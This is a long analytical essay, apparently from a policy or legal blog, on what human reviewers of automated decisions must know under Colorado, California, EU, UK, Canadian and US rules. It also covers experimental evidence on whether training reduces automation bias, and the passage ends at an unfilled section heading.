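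Records of the evidence a reviewer consulted can help to tell a rubber stamp from a real review. The system can log which documents the reviewer opened, and the reviewer can note which of them mattered and why. In a comment on Colorado's October draft, published by Contestability, Kerry Thornhill proposed keeping records of what reviewers actually considered. If a reviewer noted that a payslip confirmed the applicant's income, for example, an auditor could open the payslip to check.

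But even a specific, well-documented reason can be a bad one. When van Terheyden first appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records did not show a "previously documented" vitamin D deficiency. The reason was specific to his case, and the doctor may well have read the records. But van Terheyden had taken the test to find out whether he had a deficiency, so the lack of an earlier diagnosis was hardly an argument against it. A blind second review by a competent doctor would probably have caught this mistake, while a log of opened documents would not have.

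### Colorado's evidence of independent judgement

Colorado's adopted rules now list the kinds of evidence that a deployer can use to show that a person decided independently. Staney gives five:

- The decision-maker independently examined substantial information besides the system's output.
- The decision-maker had enough time for this.
- The decision-maker had authority to carry out a separate review.
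- The decision-maker knew the subject well enough.
- The deployer reached a decision that differed from the output.

The deployer needs evidence of a real review to rebut the presumption that a score influenced the decision. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

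The first kind of evidence is the strongest because it shows what the decision-maker did. The next three show only whether the decision-maker could have done a real review. For example, a doctor with an hour, full authority and thirty years' experience can still click "approve" after a second. An employer that relies on those three kinds should also produce the time logs and some of the notes.

The fifth sign, disagreement with the system's output, is the weakest. A reviewer who changes cases at random will often disagree with the output. And if a disagreement in one case counted as evidence about another, an employer could override a few unimportant recommendations to protect the rest. Disagreement is more persuasive when it concerns the decision in dispute and comes with a reason. Crenshaw's point that an independent reviewer may agree with the system also applies here, since an employer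 with a good system will have fewer disagreements to show.

In August, the department had considered two standards, which differed mainly in how hard the presumption would be to rebut. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) thought the second would have been easier to satisfy, given how companies work today. A lenient standard would let more employers argue that the law doesn't cover their tools, and their rejected applicants would then also lose the right to an appeal. So it makes sense to ask for good evidence at this stage.

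### Does a full reversal show that a review was meaningful?

For the appeal review, the August draft included a much simpler test. It stated that a full reversal of the original decision "indicates that human review was meaningful". A reversal shows that the reviewer could change the outcome, which was how the draft defined a meaningful review. But the law also expects the reviewer to consider the relevant primary evidence, and a reversal doesn't show that anyone looked at it.

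Suppose 1,000 people appeal and 200 of them received a wrong decision. A careful reviewer reverses 180 of the wrong decisions and upholds the other 820. Another reviewer tosses a coin for each case and reverses about 500, including only about 100 of the wrong ones. Under the draft's test, which treats reversals as signs of meaningful review, the coin-tosser shows nearly three times as many signs as the careful reviewer.

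Organisations have reasons to reverse decisions without examining them. A shop may give in over a small sum because a review would cost more. The patients suing UnitedHealth allege that it paid certain claims to keep them out of court. A reversal without individual review can also be the right thing to do. Michigan overturned every fraud finding that rested on an unanswered questionnaire. Failing to answer does not prove fraud, so there was no need to study each file.

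The draft did not require a review to end in a reversal, and it accepted the review in which a shop confirmed its refusal of a credit card. A tenant who gets her lease back has little reason to care how carefully the reviewer read her evidence. The danger is that a deployer will cite its reversals as evidence that it properly reviewed the decisions it upheld. If it reverses 50 decisions on appeal and upholds 950, only the 950 people whose appeals failed still need to know whether anyone read their files, so a regulator should take its sample from those cases.

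## What do the rules require reviewers to know?

Most rules on automated decisions mention at least one of three kinds of knowledge: subject, system and procedural. They rarely state how much a reviewer needs or how anyone should check it. Subject and system knowledge help a reviewer recognise errors that they could otherwise miss even after reading the whole file. A reviewer also needs procedural knowledge to conduct a fair review, including knowing when to ask for more evidence and how to explain the result.

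### Colorado's standards for reviewers

The August draft of Colorado's rules is more detailed than most. The Colorado Department of Law proposed that, "whenever feasible", the reviewer must not have made the original decision or work under the person who made it. A colleague of the same rank or the first decision-maker's boss could do the review. If the system made the decision alone, the draft would apparently allow a review by the manager who chose the system, who may not want to find mistakes in it.

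A small company may have no reviewer who is both independent and knowledgeable. Suppose a workshop with 12 employees turns down a welder, and the foreman who rejected him is the only person there who can judge a weld. The draft relaxes the independence standard where independence isn't feasible but makes no exception for knowledge of the subject, so the foreman might review his own decision. Paying a welder from another firm for an hour would be better and wouldn't cost much.

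The reviewer's understanding of the subject has to match the nature of the adverse outcome and the harm it causes. It is sensible to send the most serious cases to the most knowledgeable people, but harm is a poor guide to how hard a decision is to review. A family's energy subsidy may depend on one figure in a payslip, which almost anyone can check. In another of the department's examples, a software developer misses a promotion because of six years of performance scores and a coding test. She still has her job, so the harm is smaller, but only a programmer could tell whether the test marked a valid solution as wrong. The word "nature" may be broad enough to cover this difficulty.

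The draft also lists three subjects that a reviewer's training must include, and the developer's case shows why each one matters.

The first requirement is to know how to make decisions accurately and objectively, which is procedural knowledge. In the developer's case, two people had already reviewed and approved the system's recommendation. A trained appeal reviewer would judge her work by the same criteria applied to the other candidates, and would not assume that the earlier approvals were correct.

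Second, reviewers must know what information the system considers, along with certain factors listed in the law. The draft's cross-reference to those factors leaves out a subsection number. The department probably meant the system's intended use, limitations, inputs and principal factors, because the deployer must keep a record of the reviewer's access to those same items. With this knowledge, a reviewer could find out whether the system gives a performance score from six years ago as much weight as last year's.

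Third, reviewers must know the subject matter well enough to recognise when more primary evidence would be valuable and to understand that evidence when it arrives. This is the most useful of the training requirements because it describes an ability that an employer could test. The employer could give a trainee ten files, with an important document removed from five of them, and see whether the trainee asks for the missing documents.

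But the draft doesn't require such a test, set a number of training hours, or give a date for a refresher. The deployer has to keep a record of the reviewer's "relevant training", but a certificate from a 20-minute video might be enough. It is unclear whether long experience of the subject counts as training.

### Where reviewers get their knowledge of the system

A deployer can't teach its reviewers about a system it doesn't understand, so the August draft requires the developer to explain which decisions the system is for, which uses are inappropriate, and what data it needs. Where appropriate, the developer also has to explain how to work out the main reasons for a particular output. It can withhold trade secrets but still has to give the deployer enough information to meet the law's requirements. A company that builds another developer's system into its own product has to pass on the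 original developer's documents.

The reviewer needs this information at the start of an appeal, when deciding what kind of review could change the outcome. The draft lists several reasons to look beyond the system's output: the system may have considered the wrong factors or lacked important information, the developer may not have intended it for this type of decision, or the person's circumstances may be unusual. A reviewer who doesn't know the system's intended use is unlikely to notice, for example, that an employer is using a tool for entry-level jobs to choose managers.

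At the end of the review, the deployer has to tell the person what type of review it carried out, which factors the reviewer considered, and why the reviewer confirmed or changed the decision. The reasons must concern the person's evidence and can't just repeat the system's general logic. The developer would therefore need an answer like "Your solution to question 4 fails on an empty list" rather than "our model weighs performance and technical skill."

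The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*, a statement of purpose for the draft, warned that comments might lead to "significant changes". Staney's account of the adopted rules confirms that AI may not assist in the review but doesn't mention independence or the three training subjects. Those requirements may have survived in some form, since the October draft still had detailed standards for reviewers. A deployer designing a training course should check the wording in the department's redline of 18 November.

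At the earlier stage, an employer has to show that a hiring manager decided independently of a score. Staney's list of accepted evidence for this includes subject expertise but not knowledge of the system. This makes some sense, because a manager who really ignores the score doesn't need to know how the system produced it. But if the system also selected which applications the manager saw, even an expert can't judge the ones it left out.

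### When a company can refuse a review

Colorado's law requires a review only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable". The August draft lists seven factors for a deployer to weigh. The table applies them to two of the department's examples: the tenant whose record omitted the findings in her favour and the shopper who was refused a store credit card.

| Factor | Tenant | Shopper |
|---|---|---|
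| Type of review | Reading the findings she sent | Checking that the system worked |
| Size of the harm | She loses her home | She does without one card |
| Whether anyone can reverse it | Difficult once somebody else moves in | Easy, since the shop can issue the card later |
| Value of primary evidence | High, because it contradicts the record | Low, if her credit score is correct |
| Deployer's size and capacity | Depends on the landlord | Depends on the shop |
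| Extra cost and technical feasibility | Perhaps two hours' work | A short check, if the shop can inspect the system |
| Supply of qualified reviewers | Experienced housing staff | People who understand the system |

The tenant has the stronger claim on most of the factors, although the shopper's review may be cheaper. A shop that refused to provide a review could argue that it would cost more than it was worth to the shopper, and the draft has no rule for weighing a small harm against a small cost.

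Two of the factors depend partly on whether the deployer has trained anyone. Suppose it costs a landlord $6,000 to train a reviewer, who then spends two hours on each appeal at $40 an hour. If the landlord has already trained the reviewer, a tenant's appeal costs an extra $80. If it hasn't, it can argue that her appeal would cost $6,080 and that it has no qualified reviewer available. A landlord that neglected training would therefore have a better excuse for refusing the appeal.

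A regulator could avoid this by treating training as a cost of using the system. Spread over 60 appeals, the $6,000 adds only $100 to each. The draft puts the burden of proof on the deployer and asks for "specific evidence", so a landlord should at least have to show that it looked for a reviewer. But stricter knowledge requirements could hurt the people they are supposed to protect, because if only a few people qualify as reviewers, more companies can plausibly say they couldn't find one.

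The draft presumes that a review is reasonable after a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need", which leaves a company far fewer grounds for refusing one. In the version of the tenant's case where all the data is correct but the prediction makes no sense, a landlord that refused to audit the system would face a "particularly high burden". An audit might cost more than a year's rent, but the landlord could use the result for every other tenant the system scored.

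The draft gives housing as an example of a basic need but doesn't define the term. Food and urgent medical care presumably count, while a job or a bank account is harder to classify. "Irreversible" is also hard to apply. A public body can repay a benefit it wrongly stopped, but it may not be able to undo the eviction that followed. The department treated the loss of a lease as irreversible without asking whether the tenant could find another flat, which suggests it didn't mean the word very strictly.

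### The dispute over the standards

At the October hearing, business groups from technology, banking and other industries pressed the attorney general to revisit the rules, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. They worried about conflicts with existing laws and the short time to prepare. In August, the law firm Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) had already said the rules created more operational work than the laws suggested.

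Crenshaw argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the law requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, and that the October draft was more prescriptive. The Chamber wanted a standard based on the process in the law. A company that already trains its reviewers well might reasonably object to redesigning its course to match a state's list, especially if it operates in many states.

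But as the August draft notes, reviewers are also legally expected to consider the relevant primary evidence available, which Crenshaw's summary leaves out. The department based its subject-knowledge standard on this duty, and its reasoning seems right, since a reviewer can't properly consider a medical report or coding test they don't understand. The Chamber's objection is stronger against the independence standard, because the draft cites nothing for requiring a new reviewer, while it ties its standards on subject understanding, training and authority to specific parts of the law.

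The Chamber did not object to every knowledge requirement. Crenshaw wanted the decision-maker's understanding of the subject to help determine whether the law covers a tool. In August, Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) explained that, under the more lenient of the two standards then proposed, an employer could keep a tool outside the law if a qualified person did meaningful work beyond the tool's output. The department chose that standard in October, with the Chamber's support. An employer therefore has a reason to train its first-line reviewers, because good evidence of their independent judgement may free it from having to offer appeals.

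If the department would not delay the rules, Crenshaw wanted it to phase them in, starting with the most important duties, such as meaningful human review. This would have been a reasonable compromise, since a company can train a few reviewers sooner than it can trace every source of its data.

Consumer groups had the opposite complaint. In a joint comment, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the proposed rules a positive step but objected to provisions that deployers could use to evade their responsibilities. EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams made the same argument at the hearing.

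EPIC doesn't single out the reviewer standards in its announcement, but its criticism fits some of their wording. A company could interpret "whenever feasible" loosely and argue that a brief course is "commensurate" with the harm, and the person who appealed would have trouble disputing this. The deployer must keep a record of the reviewer's training, but the draft doesn't require it to include that record in its answer to the appeal. Adding a sentence about the reviewer's qualifications to that answer would take very little effort.

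### Two approaches in California

Whether California's privacy regulations apply to a business depends partly on what its human reviewer knows. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business is exempt if the reviewer understands the system's output and how to use it, examines it together with the rest of the evidence, and has the power to reach a different decision.

The first part of the test requires reviewers to know about the system. The test doesn't separately require them to know the subject, although they need some knowledge of it to analyse other relevant information. An assistant in a letting office might know that a score of 82 means a high risk of property damage, but not know whether a previous landlord's complaint was fair. Failing the test only brings a business within the regulations, so a business can also choose not to train anyone and offer people an opt-out or an appeal instead.

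California's SB 1120, which has applied to health insurers since January 2025, requires reviewers to have clinical knowledge. An automated tool may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, can make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

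The wording leaves some doubt about whether "competent" applies to physicians as well as to the other professionals. If it doesn't, a psychiatrist could refuse a request for a knee replacement. The better reading is surely that physicians must also understand the clinical question, because a licence alone is little evidence that they do.

SB 1120 doesn't require the clinician to know anything about the insurer's software. That is defensible if she decides from the full medical record, since she is then assessing the patient's case rather than checking the software. But if the software summarises the record for her, the lack of a requirement is a weakness. A cardiologist may notice that a summary is medically odd, but she won't notice that the software left out a test result unless she knows to look for it.

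### What European rules require

The EU's AI Act covers knowledge of the AI system in more detail than knowledge of the subject matter. Article 14 covers the design of high-risk systems, which include many that screen job applicants, score borrowers or assess claims for public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output and override it. The article also calls for those people to remain aware of automation bias, a term that Colorado's August draft doesn't use.

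Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. The deployer decides what is necessary. A bank could reasonably conclude that someone overseeing its credit scores must understand lending, but the article doesn't explicitly require this. These duties concern oversight while the system is in use, and the Act gives people no general right to have a human reconsider a decision.

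Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed the date to 2 December 2027. An employer in Paris that uses a high-risk hiring tool has 16 more months to prepare.

Article 4 took effect in February 2025 and covers other AI systems too. Its original wording requires developers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff have enough "AI literacy", taking into account the staff's experience and education and the people the system affects. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage such training. Neither the original nor the proposal sets training hours, a test or a refresher interval, but deployers should check the amended wording.

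The Platform Work Directive requires companies to give the people who oversee their automated systems "competence, training and authority". The same standard applies to the contact person with whom a courier can discuss a decision. The directive sets no separate standard of knowledge for whoever answers her formal request for a review. Companies must also evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years. An evaluation could show that reviewers need more training, but the two-year interval does not apply to the training.

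The Digital Services Act requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff". This wording seems to allow one qualified person to supervise many unqualified moderators. It also doesn't define the qualifications, which would have to vary, since judging a Danish joke requires good Danish and judging a vaccine claim requires some medical knowledge. Very large platforms must publish information about their moderators' qualifications, languages and training, which at least lets outsiders compare companies.

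In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act requires "meaningful" human involvement without saying what the human must know. In its older guidance on AI and data protection, the Information Commissioner's Office advises organisations to teach reviewers how the system works, when it might mislead them, and how their own expertise should complement it. Reviewers should also learn how often the system could be wrong and be able to explain why they accepted or rejected its output.

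The advice about error rates is particularly good, and no other rule discussed here is as explicit about them. A reviewer who knows that about 4 in 100 recommendations are wrong has reason to be suspicious after approving 500 in a row. But guidance doesn't bind organisations the way the Act does. The regulator issued its 2026 guidance on automated decisions as a draft for consultation, so organisations should look for a final version before relying on its details.

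### Training schedules in Canada and Washington

Canada comes closest to setting a training schedule. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments and sorts systems into four levels by their effect on people. The levels range from decisions with minor, easily reversed effects to decisions with very serious, irreversible ones.

At the lowest level, the directive requires no training. At the second, the department must provide documents on how the system works. At the third, staff must also complete training courses. The highest level requires recurring courses and a way to verify that staff have completed them. Colorado also holds that knowledge should match the harm, but the directive is clearer because a department can look up which duties apply to it.

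The courses mainly cover the system's design, function and use, so that employees can review and explain its operation. A benefits officer could complete every course and still not recognise a forged payslip. The directive doesn't set how long a course must be or how often employees must take one, and verifying that an official completed a course doesn't show that she learned anything.

In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 sets similar duties for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. The people who operate the AI need enough training and assessment to interpret its output, act on it and manage the risks. The training should be specific to the system and repeated at intervals each agency chooses. Requiring "assessment" comes close to requiring a test, but the memorandum doesn't set a pass mark or specify what an employee who fails may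 no longer do.

### Why so few rules set hours or tests

The table sorts the duties by the kind of knowledge they require. A dash means the rule doesn't clearly require that kind of knowledge.

| Rule | Subject knowledge | System knowledge | Procedural knowledge | Hours, test or refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, August draft | Matched to the outcome and its harm | Information used and other listed factors | Accuracy and objectivity | None |
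| California, privacy regulations | — | How to interpret and use the output | Analysing other relevant information | None |
| California, SB 1120 | Licensed and competent in the clinical issue | — | Considering the patient's history and circumstances | None beyond the licence |
| EU, AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | "Necessary competence" | Capacities, limits and interpretation of output | Awareness of automation bias | None |
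| EU, Platform Work Directive | "Competence" for the job | — | "Training" for the job | None |
| EU, Digital Services Act | "Appropriately qualified" | — | — | None |
| UK, older regulator's guidance | How expertise complements the system | How it works and how often it may be wrong | Explaining the decision | None |
| Canada, federal directive | — | Design, function and use | Reviewing and explaining | Courses at level three; recurring at level four |
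| US, M-25-21 | — | Interpreting output and managing risks | Acting on output | Assessment and periodic training; agency sets the interval |

Legislators have a good reason not to require a fixed number of training hours. The same law may cover decisions about store cards and decisions about homes, and a system that checks one income limit takes far less time to learn than one that combines hundreds of factors. A ten-hour minimum would waste time for reviewers of the simple system and might be too short for reviewers of the complex one. Companies would also be tempted to buy the cheapest ten-hour course.

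However, a word such as "sufficient" gives deployers little guidance and regulators little to measure. Many employers haven't even included the work in job descriptions. Staney cites a JobAssist survey of almost 5,000 workers in which 59 per cent of those using several AI systems said managing them had become a meaningful part of their job. Only 24 per cent said it appeared in their job description or performance goals. Not all of these workers were reviewing decisions about people, but an employer that hasn't written down a task is unlikely to have worked out what training it requires.

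SB 1120 avoids this problem by relying on the medical profession's own standards. A physician licensed in California has passed examinations and must complete 50 hours of continuing education every two years, but none of those hours has to cover the software that recommended refusing the patient's treatment.

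## Does training help reviewers catch the system's errors?

Training can make people more suspicious of a system's recommendations, but the evidence is mixed on whether it helps them tell wrong recommendations from right ones. Most of the experiments involve students or online volunteers, though one tested doctors who had all taken a fairly long course on AI.

### Doctors with 20 hours of training

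*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The training covered what large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can do, how to word requests to them and how to evaluate their answers. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six patients. About 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

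Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The group given unaltered suggestions averaged 84.9 per cent, and the group given flawed ones averaged 73.3 per cent. The top choice was the right diagnosis in 90.5 per cent of cases in the unaltered group and 76.1 per cent in the flawed group. But the flawed group also got sound suggestions for three of its six patients. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the flawed group chose the right diagnosis in only about 62 per cent of cases for the three with flawed suggestions.

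Trained doctors can therefore still be badly misled. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because all 44 physicians had taken it. Training had evidently left room for improvement in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, whose scores rose by 7.6 points when the screen showed ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case.

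Researchers have to compare trained and untrained people on the same cases to find out what training adds. The type of training also matters. A course in general AI literacy covers how systems work and where they fail. Reviewers can also be warned that the system makes mistakes, or that people tend to follow it even when it is wrong. In practice sessions, they work on cases where the trainer knows the system is wrong. With feedback, they learn which of their own past decisions were right.

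### General AI literacy

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) describes an experiment in which 36 Estonian secondary-school students were given eight maths puzzles, each with a solution from ChatGPT. Four of the solutions were wrong. Beforehand, 19 students read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. The other 17 read only a general introduction, which took them about three and a half minutes less.

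The students with the longer text accepted 48.7 per cent of the wrong solutions, compared with 55.9 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8 per cent of the correct solutions, compared with 19.1 per cent, a statistically significant difference. On average, each rejected 0.3 more wrong solutions and 0.7 more correct ones than a student in the other group.

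People who rejected a wrong solution often didn't find the right one. The two groups together rejected a wrong solution 69 times but then chose the correct answer only 22 times, not much better than guessing among four options. A reviewer who senses that a benefit calculation is wrong still has to know how to do the calculation to correct it.

The study was too small to show that the text had no effect on how often students accepted wrong solutions. To detect a difference of seven points reliably, the researchers would have needed about 250 students in each group. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments with better results. A five-minute text by Morrill and Noetel (2023) reduced both kinds of mistake. In Chiang and Yin (2021), people accepted less wrong advice after reading a short text explaining that an AI system performs worse on unfamiliar data. That text may have worked because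 people learned from it when to be suspicious, whereas a general account of how language models predict words gives a student no reason to doubt the solution to one puzzle more than another.

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. The 76 pupils who attended learned how language models fail and practised judging a chatbot's answers and improving their questions to it. Two days later, these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these left out essential information.

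Pupils who attended the workshop used 51.5 per cent of the poor questions, compared with 66.7 per cent for the other pupils. They used the good questions almost as often as the others (74.4 per cent compared with 79.2 per cent). After using a poor question, they asked the chatbot a follow-up 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the others.

These pupils seem to have become more discerning as well as more suspicious. But the school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who attended it missed the test, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The workshop also combined explanation with practice. Practice seems the more likely cause of the improvement, because the Estonian text had so little effect, but the workshop also lasted two hours and the text only four minutes.

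### Warnings about errors

In an older review of research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey examined studies of people who work with automated systems, such as pilots and control-room operators. They concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias, and that experts were prone to it too. They attributed the bias largely to limited attention, since people with several tasks stop watching the one the machine seems to be handling. Telling a busy reviewer to be careful does not remove the other tasks that compete for her attention.

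Some newer experiments are more encouraging. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked 175 students to classify images of tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease. Anyone could do this by checking whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI system recommended an answer for each of 60 images and was always wrong about one type of image, which appeared ten times.

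Students who had read that 20 per cent of the system's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13 per cent of the ten images on which the system was wrong. The error rate was 20 per cent among students who had read that 80 per cent of the recommendations were correct, and 29 per cent among those who had read neither statement. Only the difference between 13 and 29 per cent was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the ten images. The warning did not noticeably harm performance on images where the system was right. But in a later experiment, people who had received a warning still made more errors than people who worked without any AI.

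The students who had read nothing about accuracy best estimated how often the system was wrong. Their estimate was 22 per cent, against a true figure of 17, yet they followed its mistakes most often. If an organisation teaches its reviewers the error rate, as Britain's data protection regulator advises, it seems best to state it as the percentage of cases the system gets wrong. However, reviewers who know the rate can still miss individual errors.

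The warning in this experiment was also easy to act on, because a student only had to look at the image to see the right answer. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) used harder tasks. In four experiments, 131 people either sorted shapes by rules they had to work out for themselves or judged whether pictures were real photographs. The researchers told some of them to stay sceptical and check every piece of AI advice. These participants accepted 44 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 46 per cent for the others, and gained slightly less from the correct advice.

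Even researching a system's answer can make its errors harder to catch. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that an AI model was right most of the time but not always. In one of their two studies, people read a long answer from the model and then researched the question online. Afterwards they were more confident in the answer, even when it was wrong, presumably because they had looked for evidence that supported it. An appeal reviewer who reads the refusal letter first could likewise become more confident in a mistaken decision after studying the file.

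In the other study, half of the 192 participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before they discussed the question with it. This improved their accuracy where the model was wrong, but not overall. Reviewers could learn a similar habit of writing down the best case for the opposite outcome before they decide.

People who already distrust AI do seem to make better reviewers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that they believed an AI system had taken from company reports. Participants who had said in an earlier survey that they were sceptical of AI caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. Teaching scepticism may not have the same effect as already being sceptical, since the participants whom Peters and Scharlau told to be sceptical hardly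 changed their behaviour. The sceptics in *Bias in the Loop* may also have been more careful people in general.

### Practice on cases where the system is wrong

*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) was an early test of this kind of training. Its 24 participants controlled a simulated industrial process with the help of a program that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the program fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. The result is promising, but people who check more thoroughly don't necessarily catch more errors, and 24 participants are too few to show how many more they might catch.

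Encountering errors at work may not be enough to teach reviewers to catch them. In experiments by Peters and Scharlau, the share of correct advice fell in stages from 90 per cent to 45 per cent partway through. Participants noticed and reported less trust in the system, but after the period of poor advice ended, they performed no better than before it.

Practice can also focus on the system's patterns. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), tutorials based on a computer model's findings taught people to spot fake online reviews. They improved but still performed much worse than the model. The paper recommends that tutorials show a model's strengths as well as its weaknesses. A trainer who shows reviewers 20 failures in a row teaches them that the system usually fails, which is probably false.

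### Feedback on a reviewer's own decisions

There is little direct evidence on whether it helps to tell reviewers how their past decisions turned out. The nearest experiment is *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), which tested a tutorial for people who misjudged how well they had done on a first set of tasks. The tutorial made no significant difference overall to their performance or their use of the AI, but it helped those who had overrated themselves and harmed those who had underrated themselves. The second group presumably learned they were better than they thought and began to ignore advice they should have taken.

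Reviewers probably need different training depending on the mistakes they make. Those who accept nearly every recommendation need to see the system's errors they missed, while those who override too often need to see the correct recommendations they changed. The same lecture on automation bias would probably help only the first group.

Appeals give reviewers biased feedback because people don't appeal decisions in their favor. Suppose a first-line reviewer at a bank wrongly refuses ten loans and wrongly approves ten. If three of the refused applicants appeal and win, the reviewer hears about three wrongful refusals and no wrongful approvals. Over time, the reviewer might learn to approve more applications without getting any better at judging them. Feedback based on a random sample of decisions, checked by a second reviewer, avoids this problem.

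### When training makes reviewers reject correct outputs

The Estonian students show the main danger of training, which is that reviewers overcorrect and change recommendations that were right. Researchers call this under-reliance, and the opposite mistake over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines the goal as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting accordingly. By that definition, a person who accepts everything from a very accurate system isn't relying on it appropriately, even though most of their decisions will be right.

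The measure d′ ("d-prime") captures how well a reviewer distinguishes wrong outputs from correct ones, separately from how readily she rejects outputs in general. If *H* is the share of wrong outputs she rejects and *F* is the share of correct ones she rejects, then d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means she distinguishes them better. A reviewer who rejects half of the wrong outputs and half of the correct ones has a d′ of zero, as does one who rejects 5 per cent of each.

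The table gives each result first without the training and then with it. The d′ figures are rough because they come from group averages. For the French workshop, the "outputs" are the suggested questions.

| Training | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about ChatGPT (Puppart and Aru) | 44% → 51% | 19% → 37% | 0.7 → 0.4 |
| Two-hour workshop (Clerc and colleagues) | 33% → 49% | 21% → 26% | 0.4 → 0.6 |
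| "20% of recommendations are wrong" (Vicente and Matute) | 71% → 87% | 1% → 2% | 2.9 → 3.3 |
| Instruction to stay sceptical (Peters and Scharlau) | 54% → 56% | 14% → 15% | 1.2 → 1.2 |

In all four cases, training increased the share of wrong outputs that people rejected. A study that reported only that column would make every intervention look at least slightly useful. The Estonian students' small gain came with a much larger loss in the second column. The French result looks better, but the improvement in telling right outputs from wrong ones was not statistically significant.

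A high override rate does not show that reviewers are catching errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode an AI system in 30.5 per cent of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8 per cent of trials and wrong advice in only 9.7 per cent, so about two overrides in three were mistakes. The system was right 75 per cent of the time, but participants followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice in only about 64 per cent of trials, so they would have done better to accept all of its advice.

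A change can also make reviewers more likely to accept correct answers but much less likely to resist wrong ones. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with an AI model's help. Physicians who had been wrong accepted a correct answer from the model 77 per cent of the time when it came with a supporting citation, against 34 per cent without one. But those who had been right resisted a wrong answer 35 per cent of the time when it came with a citation, against 92 per cent without one.

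In some settings, people already reject too many correct AI answers. Teams answering quiz-style questions in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) missed 3.9 per cent of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer, while the AI misled them in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had been right. A course on automation bias would have addressed the second problem, which was the smaller one.

### Why the same course may suit appeals better

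The harm from overcorrection depends on how many outputs are wrong. If a course raised the share of errors that reviewers catch from 50 to 65 per cent, and the share of correct outputs they reject from 5 to 6 per cent, that would be an excellent result by the standards of these experiments.

| | First-line review | Appeal review |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs among them | 400 | 400 |
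| Additional errors caught | 60 | 60 |
| Additional correct outputs changed | 96 | 6 |

In first-line review, the course would cause more wrong decisions than it prevented. It would clearly be worthwhile in appeals, where a much larger share of the decisions is likely to be wrong. A course that works for an organisation's appeal reviewers may therefore not work for the people who check every recommendation.

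The two kinds of mistake may also do different amounts of harm. If all the outputs are refusals to renew a lease, the 60 additional errors caught could let 60 tenants keep their homes, while the 96 additional reversals would leave landlords with tenants who may not pay. Many people would accept that trade-off. But if the system recommends approving an applicant who should succeed, an overcautious reviewer who rejects the application harms that applicant.

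None of the experiments described here tested people who decide appeals for a living. The participants mostly saw between six and a few hundred short cases, and the system was often wrong in a quarter or half of them. A reviewer who meets one error in every 25 files, after months of correct ones, will find it harder to stay alert. But an appeal usually comes with the person's explanation of what went wrong, which no student in these experiments received. A good objection may direct a reviewer's attention to the error better than any warning in a course.

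### What changes after months of use

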